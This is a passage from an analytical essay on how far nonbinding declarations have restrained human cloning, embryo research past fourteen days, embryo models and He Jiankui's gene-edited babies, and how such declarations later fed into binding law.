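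The declaration became part of at least one law. The city of Buenos Aires adopted it in 2001 as a guide to regulating research on the human genome. Slovakia instead took the wording of its cloning ban from a protocol to a European treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it.

Bans cannot be the whole explanation, because some places had none. Russia's five-year ban lapsed in 2007, and parliament did not restore it until 2010. No one is known to have attempted cloning there in the meantime, though three years is a short time and the procedure barely worked. The United States had no federal ban either, but the FDA claimed authority over reproductive cloning. In 2001 FDA investigators visited a West Virginia laboratory that Clonaid had set up with money from a man who wanted to clone his dead baby son. The company agreed not to attempt cloning in the United States. The project had come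 close to violating UNESCO's 1997 declaration, which had not discouraged anyone involved, before the regulator intervened.

Few people wanted cloned children. Most infertile couples could use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated eggs or sperm, which were cheaper and far safer. But there was some demand, as the West Virginia case shows, and some owners now pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog.

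Fear of disgrace probably kept the most capable scientists from trying to clone a person. Those who could do nuclear transfer well worked at universities and research institutes, and reproductive cloning would have ended their careers. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, publicly opposed it. The people who announced plans to clone a child had much less to lose and no record of cloning anything. Condemnation of human cloning began within days of the news about Dolly, months before UNESCO had a text, so the UNESCO declaration recorded an opinion that scientists already held.

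Together, these explanations account for the absence of human clones, and Article 11 adds little to them. UNESCO's own working group concluded in 2008 that a nonbinding declaration was not sufficient and recommended a binding treaty, which governments have still not agreed on.

### Research cloning after the UN vote

Research cloning is a better test of the 2005 declaration, because scientists wanted to do it and several governments were willing to let them. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises how delegates explained their votes that February. Britain's delegate said the text would not affect his country's approach and that research cloning would remain legal. Japan's delegate said much the same. Belgium and Sweden did not feel bound by the text, and China's delegate called it vague and not binding on his government.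 Norway already banned both kinds of cloning but voted no because its delegate saw no merit in a nonbinding declaration.

British scientists continued their cloning research after the declaration. In August 2004, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research, had licensed a team in Newcastle to clone human embryos, and in February 2005 it gave Wilmut a licence. The health secretary, John Reid, said the declaration would make no difference to British stem cell research, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with fertility and genetics. About ten weeks after the vote, the Newcastle team announced that it had made a cloned human embryo.

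That same week in May 2005, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University made much bigger news by reporting eleven new stem cell lines matched to individual patients. He had already reported in *Science* in 2004 that his team had derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Scientists around the world congratulated him, and few of them seem to have thought he was defying the United Nations. If the declaration had stigmatized research cloning at all, the stigma should have been visible then.

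Both papers were fraudulent. After a former member of the team contacted a television programme, the university investigated and concluded in January 2006 that Hwang had no stem cells from cloned embryos. *Science* retracted the papers. The team had used more than 2,000 human eggs, paid some of the women who provided them, and taken eggs from two of its own junior researchers. Hwang had denied using the researchers' eggs when a journalist asked him in 2004. The Declaration of Helsinki had long called for particular caution when doctors seek consent from people who depend on them, and junior researchers depend heavily on the head of their laboratory. In 2009 a court in Seoul convicted Hwang of embezzlement and of breaking the country's bioethics law, which had banned trade in eggs from January 2005.

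UNESCO's working group notes that South Korea banned stem cell research after the fraud and lifted the ban in March 2007. Korean scientists therefore stopped this research for a while because of the scandal, not because of a declaration.

Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University finally derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and two other teams did the same with cells from adults the following year. The American government had supported the UN declaration, and its delegate had urged countries to pass laws against all human cloning. Congress passed no such law, but it did bar federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, which made the experiment harder because Mitalipov's team had to pay for it from other sources. The declaration had no visible effect on the experiment.

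By then many laboratories had lost interest for scientific reasons. In 2007 researchers in Japan and the United States turned ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. Wilmut announced that he would pursue this method instead of using his cloning licence. Any decline in the number of cloning laboratories after 2005 might therefore have had nothing to do with the United Nations.

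Laws are a more direct check on whether the declaration changed anything. The countries in the table below all changed their laws in the three years after the vote. The second column shows how each country voted in the committee's procedural vote on whether to consider the declaration first, which the declaration's supporters won.

| Country | Side in the committee | Later law | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
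| Brazil | Opponents | Banned human cloning, March 2005 | Towards the declaration |
| Sweden | Opponents | Allowed research cloning and banned reproductive cloning, April 2005 | Away, on research |
| Czech Republic | Opponents | Banned creating embryos except for implantation, April 2006 | Towards |
| Australia | Supporters | Allowed research cloning under licence, December 2006 | Away |
| Spain | Abstained | Allowed nuclear transfer to obtain stem cells, July 2007 | Away |

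Brazil's bill was already under way before the General Assembly voted, although its timing makes it look like the best case for the declaration's influence. The Brazilian delegate mentioned in February that a bill was under debate, the lower house gave it final approval on 2 March, six days before the vote, and the president signed it sixteen days after the vote. The Czech Republic's law more likely came from a European treaty it ratified in 2001, which forbids creating embryos for research. There is no sign that the declaration led any government that voted against it to change its law. Australia, which had supported it, moved in the opposite direction within two years.

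The declaration addressed both kinds of cloning in the same sentence, yet research cloning continued where national law allowed it, while reproductive cloning produced no confirmed birth anywhere. Something other than the declaration must explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that research cloning is easier, since it ends in a dish after a few days and doesn't require a surrogate mother or a healthy child. Research cloning could also make a scientist famous, as it briefly did for Hwang.

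### Where the fourteen-day limit came from

The fourteen-day limit applies to all human embryos in the laboratory, including those left over from IVF. Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, trace it to a 1979 report by an advisory board of the US health department and a 1984 report by a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The primitive streak, a groove that marks the beginning of the body's head-to-tail axis, appears at around fourteen days and is easy to see in a dish. After this point an embryo apparently can no longer split into twins, so some people argue that an individual exists only from then on.

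The limit was also easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's argument that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." A ban on cloning "inasmuch as" it offends human dignity sets no measurable limit for an inspector to check.

Britain put the limit into law in 1990, and a scientist who grows an embryo for longer can go to prison for up to ten years. Canada, South Korea and Sweden also have it in their laws. Japan relies on government guidelines, only some of which have a statute behind them. In the United States, no federal law stops a privately funded laboratory from continuing past day 14. Israel regulates embryo research without setting a limit, and countries such as Germany and Italy ban the research. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018) finds some version of the limit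 in almost every country whose rules specifically permit embryo research.

### Did it hold only while it cost nothing?

When the two committees proposed the limit, scientists could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for only five or six days. Matthews and colleagues point out that supporters of embryo research therefore gave up almost nothing by accepting it, while opponents gave up their demand for a complete ban. For more than thirty years, the limit did not affect how long scientists grew embryos, because nobody could have reached day 14 anyway. The limit may even have increased embryo research by making it acceptable to legislators who would otherwise have banned it.

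In 2016, one team in Britain and another in the United States reported growing human embryos for twelve or thirteen days. Both ended their experiments before the fourteen-day limit. British law made it a crime to go past the limit, so the British team's decision to stop doesn't show that a nonbinding guideline influenced them. The American team, at Rockefeller University in New York, faced no such law. Their decision to stop is probably the best evidence in this section that a nonbinding rule held back scientists who could have gone further.

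The evidence is still modest. The embryos were growing without any maternal tissue and were not developing entirely normally, so they might not have lasted much longer. The researchers also had to consider gatekeepers, including university reviewers and journals. In 2016 the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research explicitly set the limit at fourteen days (*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, 2025). A team that ignored them might have struggled to publish its study.

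Calls to relax the rule began almost as soon as it started to matter. In May 2021 the society stopped treating day 14 as an absolute bar. According to *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*, its new guidelines allow a specialised review body to approve longer cultures if local law permits them and the public supports them. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), she suggests it may only have been a symbol of what the public would accept.

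If the society's prohibition had been the only thing holding scientists back, some should have cultured embryos past day 14 after 2021, at least in the United States. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from an independent British ethics body, describes two reviews of published research carried out in early 2025. Neither found a study that went beyond day 14, even in countries that might permit one. The international review covered only a sample of papers and could have missed such a study, but one would have been big news. Perhaps culture methods were not yet good enough. The society had also replaced its ban with a demand for public support, which no laboratory could meet on its own, so the change was a weaker test than Montana's removal of its speed limit.

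Scientists clearly wanted to see what happens after day 14. Other groups have grown monkey embryos to about day 27, and researchers have kept blastoids, which are imitations of early human embryos made from stem cells, in culture for up to 21 days. Blastoids are an imperfect guide to what the same researchers would have done with human embryos, because they are much easier to obtain and the fourteen-day limit does not clearly apply to them. Still, the blastoid experiments make it hard to believe that nobody would have tried to grow human embryos past day 14 if there had been no limit.

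The limit may also discourage research that would end before day 14. The Progress Educational Trust, which campaigns for a longer limit, argues that permission and funding are harder to get for projects that come anywhere near day 14. The trust gives no count of abandoned projects, but a funder might plausibly hesitate over an experiment that could become illegal if it ran a day too long.

Since 2016 the limit has deprived some researchers of at least a few days of observation, and they have kept to it while arguing for a change. The claim that it held only while it restricted no one is therefore slightly too strong. Support for the 14-day figure, however, has not lasted. The HFEA recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit, to 28 days according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics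 (2026) proposed a maximum of 30 days, with a separate enforceable time limit for each project that goes beyond 14. British law still sets the limit at 14 days. Earlier in 2026 the council had stated that scientists now destroy embryos at that point because the law requires it, and no longer because they cannot keep them alive.

### Embryo models

Blastoids are one kind of stem cell-based embryo model. Scientists make these models by getting stem cells to organise themselves as an embryo would, without an egg or sperm. Some models skip the earliest stages and start out resembling an embryo that has already implanted in the womb. Counting days from fertilisation makes little sense for these, and a model can reproduce events from the third week of development without forming a primitive streak.

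The stem cell society has had to revise its guidance quickly. Its 2021 guidelines required full review only for "integrated" models, those that included both the embryo and its supporting tissues. Within a few years, researchers had made simpler models that developed in surprisingly complex ways. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the society's working group, proposed reviewing every three-dimensional human model organised like an embryo. Under the proposal, each project would need a scientific justification and a time limit, and nobody would be allowed to transfer a model to the womb of a woman or an animal, or try to grow one to viability in an artificial womb.

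The society revised its guidelines in 2025. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, welcome the clearer framework but point out that a laboratory could delay the stricter review by spreading the steps towards a complex model over several projects. They also find the boundary between an embryo model and other three-dimensional tissue unclear. No scientist has come close to producing a baby from a human embryo model, and animal embryo models transferred to a womb have so far shown only a limited ability to develop. The lack of violations of the ban on starting a pregnancy therefore does not show whether the ban restrains scientists, as was also true of the fourteen-day limit in 1984.

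Governments have begun to act too. Japan revised its national guidelines in 2026 to give researchers fairly flexible oversight while prohibiting reproductive use, as Kamisato and Akutsu (2026) explain in *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight*. France has adapted the society's recommendations, according to *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2026). Britain has no specific law on the models, but its scientists have had a voluntary code since 2024.

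An Australian statute treats some of the embryo models as human embryos, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that this interpretation has effectively halted the work there. The British code was never meant to halt research, so the contrast is weak evidence of whether scientists would obey a voluntary ban. The council supports the code for now but wants Parliament to make it illegal to implant a model in a person or an animal for reproduction.

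## The gene-edited babies of 2018

Cloning a person was so difficult that the bans on it were barely tested. Editing a human embryo became far easier once laboratories had CRISPR. By 2016 a scientist who wanted to produce a gene-edited child needed little more than CRISPR, some money and a partner who could handle embryos. In October 2018 twin girls were born in China from embryos that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited despite knowing about several nonbinding texts against doing so.

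### The rules in force

China had the oldest and clearest rule. Its science and health ministries drew up ethical principles for embryonic stem cell research in 2003 and released them in January 2004, according to Wang in *The Moral Status of the Human Embryo in Chinese Stem Cell Research*. The principles allowed scientists to keep embryos, including genetically modified ones, in culture for up to fourteen days. They also prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo in the human reproductive system, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all*. This ban had no exceptions, but it was not legally binding.

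In December 2015 the organising committee of an international summit in Washington issued a statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). Researchers could edit early embryos in the laboratory, but the modified cells "should not be used to establish a pregnancy". The committee called any clinical use, including research trials, irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It also called for regulatory oversight of clinical use, and said that no proposal yet met these conditions. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired the committee, and Paul Berg was a member. The Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted the summit and two of the committee's twelve members worked in China, so Chinese scientists could hardly dismiss the statement as a foreign rule.

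In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was more permissive. Its report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), concluded that trials "might be permitted" after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. It listed ten criteria that a country's regulations should include. The committee conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease or condition" were "necessarily vague", because societies would interpret them differently. The press release, *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed*, said that "caution does not mean prohibition".

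### How the experiment got past the checks

Most of the details come from three accounts. Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports the provincial investigation, Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports the court's verdict, and Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) is a journalist's reconstruction. The authorities published only summaries, the court heard the case in private, and all three defendants pleaded guilty, so no outsider has tested the official evidence. Officials also had a reason to blame one man and his assistants.

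He Jiankui started the project in June 2016 and assembled a team that included some foreigners. His employer, the Southern University of Science and Technology, which might have noticed the research, later said it had been unaware of it. The investigators found that he had raised the money himself rather than relying on a funder that might have demanded an ethics review. He was unusually able to do so. Chen and colleagues report that he owned six companies, held a significant share of seven, and had a personal fortune of several billion yuan.

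On 7 March 2017 He Jiankui applied for ethics approval to HarMoniCare, a women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen. He claimed in the application that the babies would be resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera, and the form bore the signatures of seven committee members. The hospital later said that its committee had never met to discuss the project and that it suspected forgery. The court found that he had forged the review documents. But Science noted in 2019 that the authorities had released no proof, and that the committee's chair had once been a director of Direct Genomics, one of his companies. Local ethics review was a weak safeguard in either case. If the signatures were forged, nobody had reviewed the experiment, and nobody who relied on the certificate had checked it with the hospital. If they were genuine, a committee chaired by his former business associate had approved something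 that China's own principles forbade.

He then recruited eight couples, each with an HIV-positive man and an HIV-negative woman, through an AIDS support group in Beijing. At the first consent meeting, on 10 June 2017, he and a junior colleague took two couples through the forms in 50 minutes. According to Chen and colleagues, the form described the project as "AIDS Vaccine Research". It mentioned that the editing tool might cut the wrong place in the genome but did not explain what that could do to a child. The couples also did not learn that washing the father's sperm before fertilisation, which the team was already doing, would prevent him from infecting the child. A real ethics committee would have read the form before any couple saw it. Two outsiders observed the meeting, but protecting the couples was not their role, and one of them, the genome scientist Yu Jun, told Science that he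 had paid little attention.

The fertility clinic was the next check. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so clinics tested their patients' blood. He Jiankui evaded the test by having other people give blood in the volunteers' place. The court also found that doctors had implanted the embryos without knowing they were edited, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. The clinic tested for HIV and had no routine reason to suspect that somebody had altered an embryo's DNA.

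One couple withdrew and five did not conceive. Two women became pregnant. The first gave birth to the twins, whom He Jiankui called Lulu and Nana, and the second had a baby in 2019.

The last check was the trial registry. An honest entry before the first couple enrolled would have made the plan public a year before any pregnancy. The figures on late registration suggest that no one is responsible for finding unregistered trials. He Jiankui registered the trial on 8 November 2018, after the twins' birth and about twenty months after recruitment began. He was preparing a paper and probably registered because journals would ask for a registration number. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found the documents online and published the story on 25 November. The journals' rule therefore helped to expose the experiment but did not prevent it.

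The editing went badly. Some people inherit a deletion of 32 DNA letters in a gene called CCR5, which leaves their immune cells without a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter them. He Jiankui wanted to disable the same gene. By his own account, one twin had changes in both copies of the gene, while the other still had a working copy and would not be protected. Chen and colleagues report that neither girl had the natural deletion and that their genomes had unintended changes elsewhere. No independent team has published a check of these results.

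### Who knew

The experiment was secret from the public, but Ryan Ferrell, a publicist who worked for He Jiankui, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew about it or suspected it. The journal *Science* interviewed several of them.

| Person | Position | What he heard | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake | He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, early on; the pregnancy in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged him to get proper approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
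| William Hurlbut | Bioethicist at Stanford | The plan, over several meetings from 2017 | Tried to talk him out of it |
| Steve Lombardi | Business consultant | The plan, in August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics; approached possible investors |
| Matthew Porteus | Stanford doctor and co-author of the 2017 report | That an ethics panel had approved the plan, in January 2018 | Rebuked him for at least half an hour |
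| Craig Mello | Nobel laureate and adviser to Direct Genomics | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected, and asked not to be kept informed |

Two unnamed people also told Science that He Jiankui said he had informed Pei Duanqing a few months before the announcement, and that Pei had strongly criticised him. Pei, who had served on both the 2015 summit committee and the 2017 committee, declined to discuss the matter. The other observer at the consent meeting was Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, cites a later STAT report that Deem regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

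Most of these people told He Jiankui that the experiment was a bad idea. Mello wrote that it was "risking the health of the child you are editing" and met no real medical need. Porteus objected that there was no medical justification and that He had not discussed the plan in public. He Jiankui listened, sometimes in silence, and went ahead with the experiment. In 1971, by contrast, one critical phone call had persuaded Berg to postpone his virus experiment.

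None of them alerted the public or, as far as anyone has reported, the Chinese authorities. Porteus assumed he had changed He Jiankui's mind and did not know the trial was already under way. Porteus also thought scientists should be able to rely on each other's discretion. In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), he questioned Baltimore's advice to tell someone in such cases, but thought he could have consulted a senior colleague without giving names. Kofler's *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (2019) reports that others cited uncertainty about what He Jiankui intended. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said scientists who knew had an ethical but not a legal responsibility to speak up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018).

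Scientists who knew of the experiment also had no obvious place to report it. A scientist in California who learns of a dubious trial in Shenzhen doesn't know which office to call, and may lose collaborators by reporting it. Chen and colleagues accept that speaking up could have harmed the scientists who knew, but argue that professional codes require scientists to report misconduct anyway. They consider those who stayed silent complicit to some degree, because the experiment stopped as soon as it became public.

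The dates mostly support the claim that speaking up could have prevented the births. If Porteus or Hurlbut had gone public in January 2018, the news would probably have come before the twins' pregnancy, which He Jiankui announced to his confidants in April. Someone who spoke up that summer could still have prevented the third birth, because the second woman was only in the early stages of pregnancy in late November. Anyone who knew of the plan only as a possibility had weaker grounds for going public, and a false accusation could have ruined an innocent man.

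### Did the 2017 criteria work as a checklist?

He Jiankui used the National Academies' report to defend himself. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *CRISPR's China Crisis*, his hospital ethics statement of March 2017 cited the report, published a few weeks earlier, in support of editing CCR5. On 26 November 2018, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had helped write the report, asked him over dinner whether he understood its principles. He answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." Begley (2019), in *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos*, wrote that it was unclear whether he believed this or wanted to spread the blame.

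| Criterion in the 2017 report | He Jiankui's experiment |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternatives | Sperm washing already prevented infection by the father |
| Only to prevent a serious disease or condition | HIV is serious, but the embryos did not have it |
| Only genes convincingly shown to cause the disease or strongly predispose to it | The ordinary version of CCR5 does not cause a disease |
| Only changes to versions that are common and linked to ordinary health | Neither twin had the natural deletion |
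| Credible data on risks and benefits | Tests on mice, monkeys and discarded embryos, with little or nothing published |
| Rigorous oversight during the trial | Forged ethics approval, according to the court |
| Plans for long-term follow-up across generations | A promise to monitor the children for 18 years |
| Maximum transparency consistent with privacy | Secret until a reporter found it |
| Continued reassessment with public participation | None |
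| Reliable safeguards against spread to less serious uses | None, and he was already looking for investors |

A generous reader might say that He Jiankui met the second criterion and part of the fifth and seventh. He did not come close to meeting the others, and for most of them that judgment does not depend on how vague wording is interpreted. The last two require public institutions that no scientist could have set up privately.

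Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian who has written on Asilomar's legacy and is William Hurlbut's son, nonetheless thinks that scientific leaders contributed to the affair by failing to draw a clear enough line. *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* similarly argues that the Academies' criteria were so ambiguous that they opened the door to edited children. If they are right, the Academies' report made such experiments more likely.

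The timing weakens the strongest version of this charge, because He Jiankui had assembled his team eight months before the report came out. Richard Hynes, who co-chaired the committee, said it was "straining the facts" to claim that the report gave him any licence. Charo asked whether anyone could believe He Jiankui would have stopped if the committee had recommended a moratorium.

The Chinese principles come close to answering Charo's question. They contained the kind of flat prohibition that critics wanted from the National Academies, and He Jiankui broke them anyway. A clearer text would probably have taught him little. According to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019), the court found that he knew he was violating state regulations and medical ethics. If he forged his ethics approval, he must also have doubted that an honest committee would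 let him proceed. In January 2017, he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before scientists resolved the safety issues would be "extremely irresponsible".

A milder version of the charge is more plausible. The report gave him something respectable to cite when justifying the plan to a hospital, to investors and perhaps to himself. It may also have affected the people he confided in. If every scientific body had treated gene-edited babies as unthinkable, a colleague who heard of such a plan might have raised the alarm at once. After February 2017, colleagues could more easily treat the matter as a disagreement over whether this particular trial met the report's conditions. William Hurlbut later said that people "weren't clear what to do". But no one has shown that the report kept anyone silent, and Porteus, who had helped write it, was the angriest of those who heard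 the plan.

The organisers of the 2018 summit kept the conditional approach after the first serious breach. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the experiment irresponsible and contrary to international norms, but also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. The organisers may have thought that scientists would respect a rule more if it allowed for progress, as the recombinant DNA rules had.

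### Punishment

The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019, as Scientific American reported in *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*. On 30 December that year, the Nanshan district court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, who worked at a medical institution in Guangdong, got two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou, from another institution, got a suspended sentence of eighteen months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. All three were also banned for life from working in assisted reproduction, according to BioNews' *Chinese scientist who created genome-edited babies jailed*.

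The court convicted them of illegal medical practice, an offence that under Chinese criminal law applies to people who treat patients without a doctor's qualification. The Guangdong investigators had said that regulations explicitly banned editing embryos for reproduction, but Chen and colleagues found no explicit and legally binding rule on altering the human genome at the time. Qiu Renzong, a Chinese bioethicist, told the 2018 summit that the lack of penalties for violating the standards was a particular problem in China, according to the National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019). Prosecutors therefore used a law that might not have applied to a fully qualified doctor who ran the same experiment.

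He Jiankui's sentence was much harsher than the penalties for earlier breaches. Martin Cline, who secretly gave two patients recombinant DNA in 1980, lost grants and the headship of his department, but he was punished under rules that came with his funding. Funders could take little from He Jiankui, and until the news broke he had reason to hope for acclaim. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article celebrating the births as a "historical breakthrough", then deleted it as criticism spread.

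### The scientists who held back

By 2018 several teams had edited human embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first such study in April 2015, eight months before the summit statement. His team tried to repair the gene that is faulty in beta thalassaemia, a blood disease, in 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies because two sperm had fertilised each egg. The editing tool cut the gene in 28 of the 54 embryos tested, and only four carried the intended repair. In 2016 another team in Guangzhou reported introducing the natural CCR5 deletion into 4 of 26 nonviable embryos. Teams in Oregon and London published studies in 2017.

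Many of these scientists had other reasons to stop. Kathy Niakan's team in London worked under a licence, and British law made it a crime to transfer an edited embryo to a woman. The US Congress had barred the FDA from reviewing any trial that would start with an edited embryo, so Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon had no lawful way to run one. At the 2018 summit, speakers from seven jurisdictions, including France, Japan and Australia, described their governments' rules, and all seven had some form of prohibition on editing embryos for reproduction.

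The Chinese teams make a better comparison because they worked under the same weak rules as He Jiankui. They had the skill to edit embryos but did not try to make babies. But Huang's results gave him a strong scientific reason not to try, since an edited child would probably have carried errors. His team had also deliberately used embryos that could never become babies, and it chose them before the summit statement existed. The 2003 principles may have influenced that choice, but so may ordinary caution, the wish to publish abroad and the prospect of disgrace.

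Counting these teams does not produce a reliable rate of violation, because the list of published studies leaves out some people capable of the work, including He Jiankui. Jennifer Doudna, a CRISPR pioneer who had invited him to a meeting in 2017, said she had no inkling of his plans, partly because he had published little or nothing in the field. A skilled outsider with money could do the work, and such people are the hardest to count and depend least on the good opinion of the field's leaders.

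Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist who ran a gene-editing laboratory at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, came closest to committing a second violation. In June 2019 he announced that he wanted to implant embryos with edited CCR5 genes in women with HIV who did not respond to drugs and might therefore infect a child during pregnancy. His medical case was stronger than He Jiankui's, but still weak. Rebrikov later turned to couples in which both partners were deaf because of mutations in the GJB2 gene, and whose children would all inherit the condition. He began editing donated eggs to practise.

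Rebrikov said he would not transfer an embryo without official permission. In October 2019 the Russian health ministry called it premature to allow gene-edited births and endorsed the World Health Organization's position against them. No one has reported that he went ahead.

Rebrikov is a rare example of a researcher who had the skill and a stated plan to create gene-edited babies, but then stopped. He announced the plan after the 2015 and 2018 summit statements were published, so they had not dissuaded him. He more likely stopped because the ministry could refuse permission, though the ministry itself cited a nonbinding international position. His plan might also have failed for other reasons. At least one deaf couple had hesitated, and he may never have had an edited embryo that he considered safe enough.

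### A failed norm or one violation?

Immediately after He Jiankui spoke at the 2018 summit, Baltimore told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Baltimore had good grounds for saying so, because about sixty people outside the study had known about it or suspected it, some for more than a year, and the public learned of it from a reporter. The summit's organisers had invited He Jiankui to speak about his earlier research, and later wrote that they had not known of the pregnancies. Yet Porteus, a member of the organising committee, had heard about the plan ten months before.

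The same events can also be read more favorably to the declarations, as one man breaking a rule that nearly everyone else accepted. He went to great lengths to hide his work, which suggests that he expected condemnation. It came quickly, much of it from China, where more than a hundred scientists signed a statement that called the experiment crazy. One or two edited pregnancies cannot prove that scientists had no norm against such experiments. In the invented example of 200 laboratories, a single violation even left an observer slightly more inclined to think that the declaration worked.

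This reading also has a weakness, because it assumes that the norm restrained other scientists. The law, the poor state of the technique or a lack of interest would have been enough to stop most of them. He Jiankui's secrecy shows that he feared the consequences of being found out, but not that a similar fear stopped anyone else.

Baltimore's criticism is strongest on detection. Scientists shared a rule against making gene-edited babies, but they had no rule, office or habit for reporting a colleague who was about to do it. As a result, nearly all the objections stayed in private conversations and emails. The case does not show whether the summit statement deterred anyone. Hynes accepted that self-regulation had not worked this time but still thought it a useful addition to government regulation.

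### Since 2018

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed the birth of a gene-edited child after the three in He Jiankui's trial. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and the British geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge wrote that they were unaware of any further attempts. Both had helped to write the summit statements, and Lovell-Badge chaired the third summit in 2023, which again called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. They had good reason to claim success, but they were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint".

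Their caution seems right. Anyone who considered repeating the experiment after December 2019 knew that He Jiankui had gone to prison, and China and other countries have since tightened their rules. Another attempt could also be under way in secret. He Jiankui recruited couples and transferred embryos for some twenty months before the news broke, even though he wanted publicity. A clinic that only wanted paying customers might keep quiet much longer.

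Technical limits are also becoming a weaker reason for restraint. *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* (Gefen, June 2026) described work at Columbia University with base editing, which changes single DNA letters and is designed to do less damage than the original CRISPR technique. The researchers never intended the embryos for pregnancy. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported that the newer method may make it possible to engineer embryos. Some companies now hope to sell embryo editing to parents. If the method becomes reliable, scientists who hold back will be choosing not to do something they could do, so their restraint will be better evidence of the rules' effect than Huang's was in 2015.

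## How declarations turn into binding rules

China's 2003 principles forbade implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they carried no penalty, and He Jiankui ignored them. Since March 2021 the same act has been a crime in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A declaration can therefore fail to restrain researchers and still supply the content of a later law. To credit the declaration with that law, we would want to find its wording or ideas in it, and we would need some reason to think the government would otherwise have done less or acted later.

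### The Declaration of Helsinki in drug regulation

The Declaration of Helsinki has probably influenced more national laws than any other text in this field. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc*, the American appeals judge Parker (2009) wrote that at least 84 countries then required informed consent in medical research, and that the declaration had spurred governments to regulate. The history he cites for the second claim describes ten countries, so the evidence that the declaration prompted regulation is much weaker than the evidence that consent rules are now common.

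The United States is one of the ten, but Congress required consent in drug trials in 1962, two years before the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki. The FDA then had to write regulations explaining what consent meant, and it drew on both the declaration and the Nuremberg Code. The codes helped define a duty that Congress had already created, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than creating the duty.

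In Europe, a 2001 directive on clinical trials cited the Declaration of Helsinki in its preamble and required member states to put consent rules into national law by 2004. The directive's own articles set out what participants must be told and who may consent for those who cannot, so courts could apply the rules without consulting the declaration. The preamble cited the 1996 version, although the World Medical Association had replaced it in October 2000. A 2014 European Union regulation likewise cited the 2008 version, which the association had replaced in 2013. Legislators were willing to borrow from the declaration without letting a private association's revisions change European law.

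The declaration also reached researchers through good clinical practice, a set of detailed guidelines for running trials. Drug regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on them in 1996. The guidelines begin with the principle that trials should follow ethical standards originating in the Declaration of Helsinki, then cover consent forms, ethics committees, record-keeping and inspections. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues note in *Germline genome editing* that most economically advanced countries have since incorporated some version of them. If a company ignores the guidelines, a regulator may reject its data, and the company can lose years of work.

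Regulators would almost certainly have agreed on common standards without the declaration, because they wanted to accept each other's trial data. Those standards would probably have included consent, since American law already required it.

### The FDA stops requiring the declaration

For many years the FDA applied the Declaration of Helsinki directly to some foreign trials. A company could run a trial abroad outside the FDA's system for investigational drugs and still use the results to seek approval, but the trial had to follow either the 1989 version of the declaration or the host country's rules, whichever protected participants better. In April 2008 the FDA replaced this condition with a requirement to follow good clinical practice.

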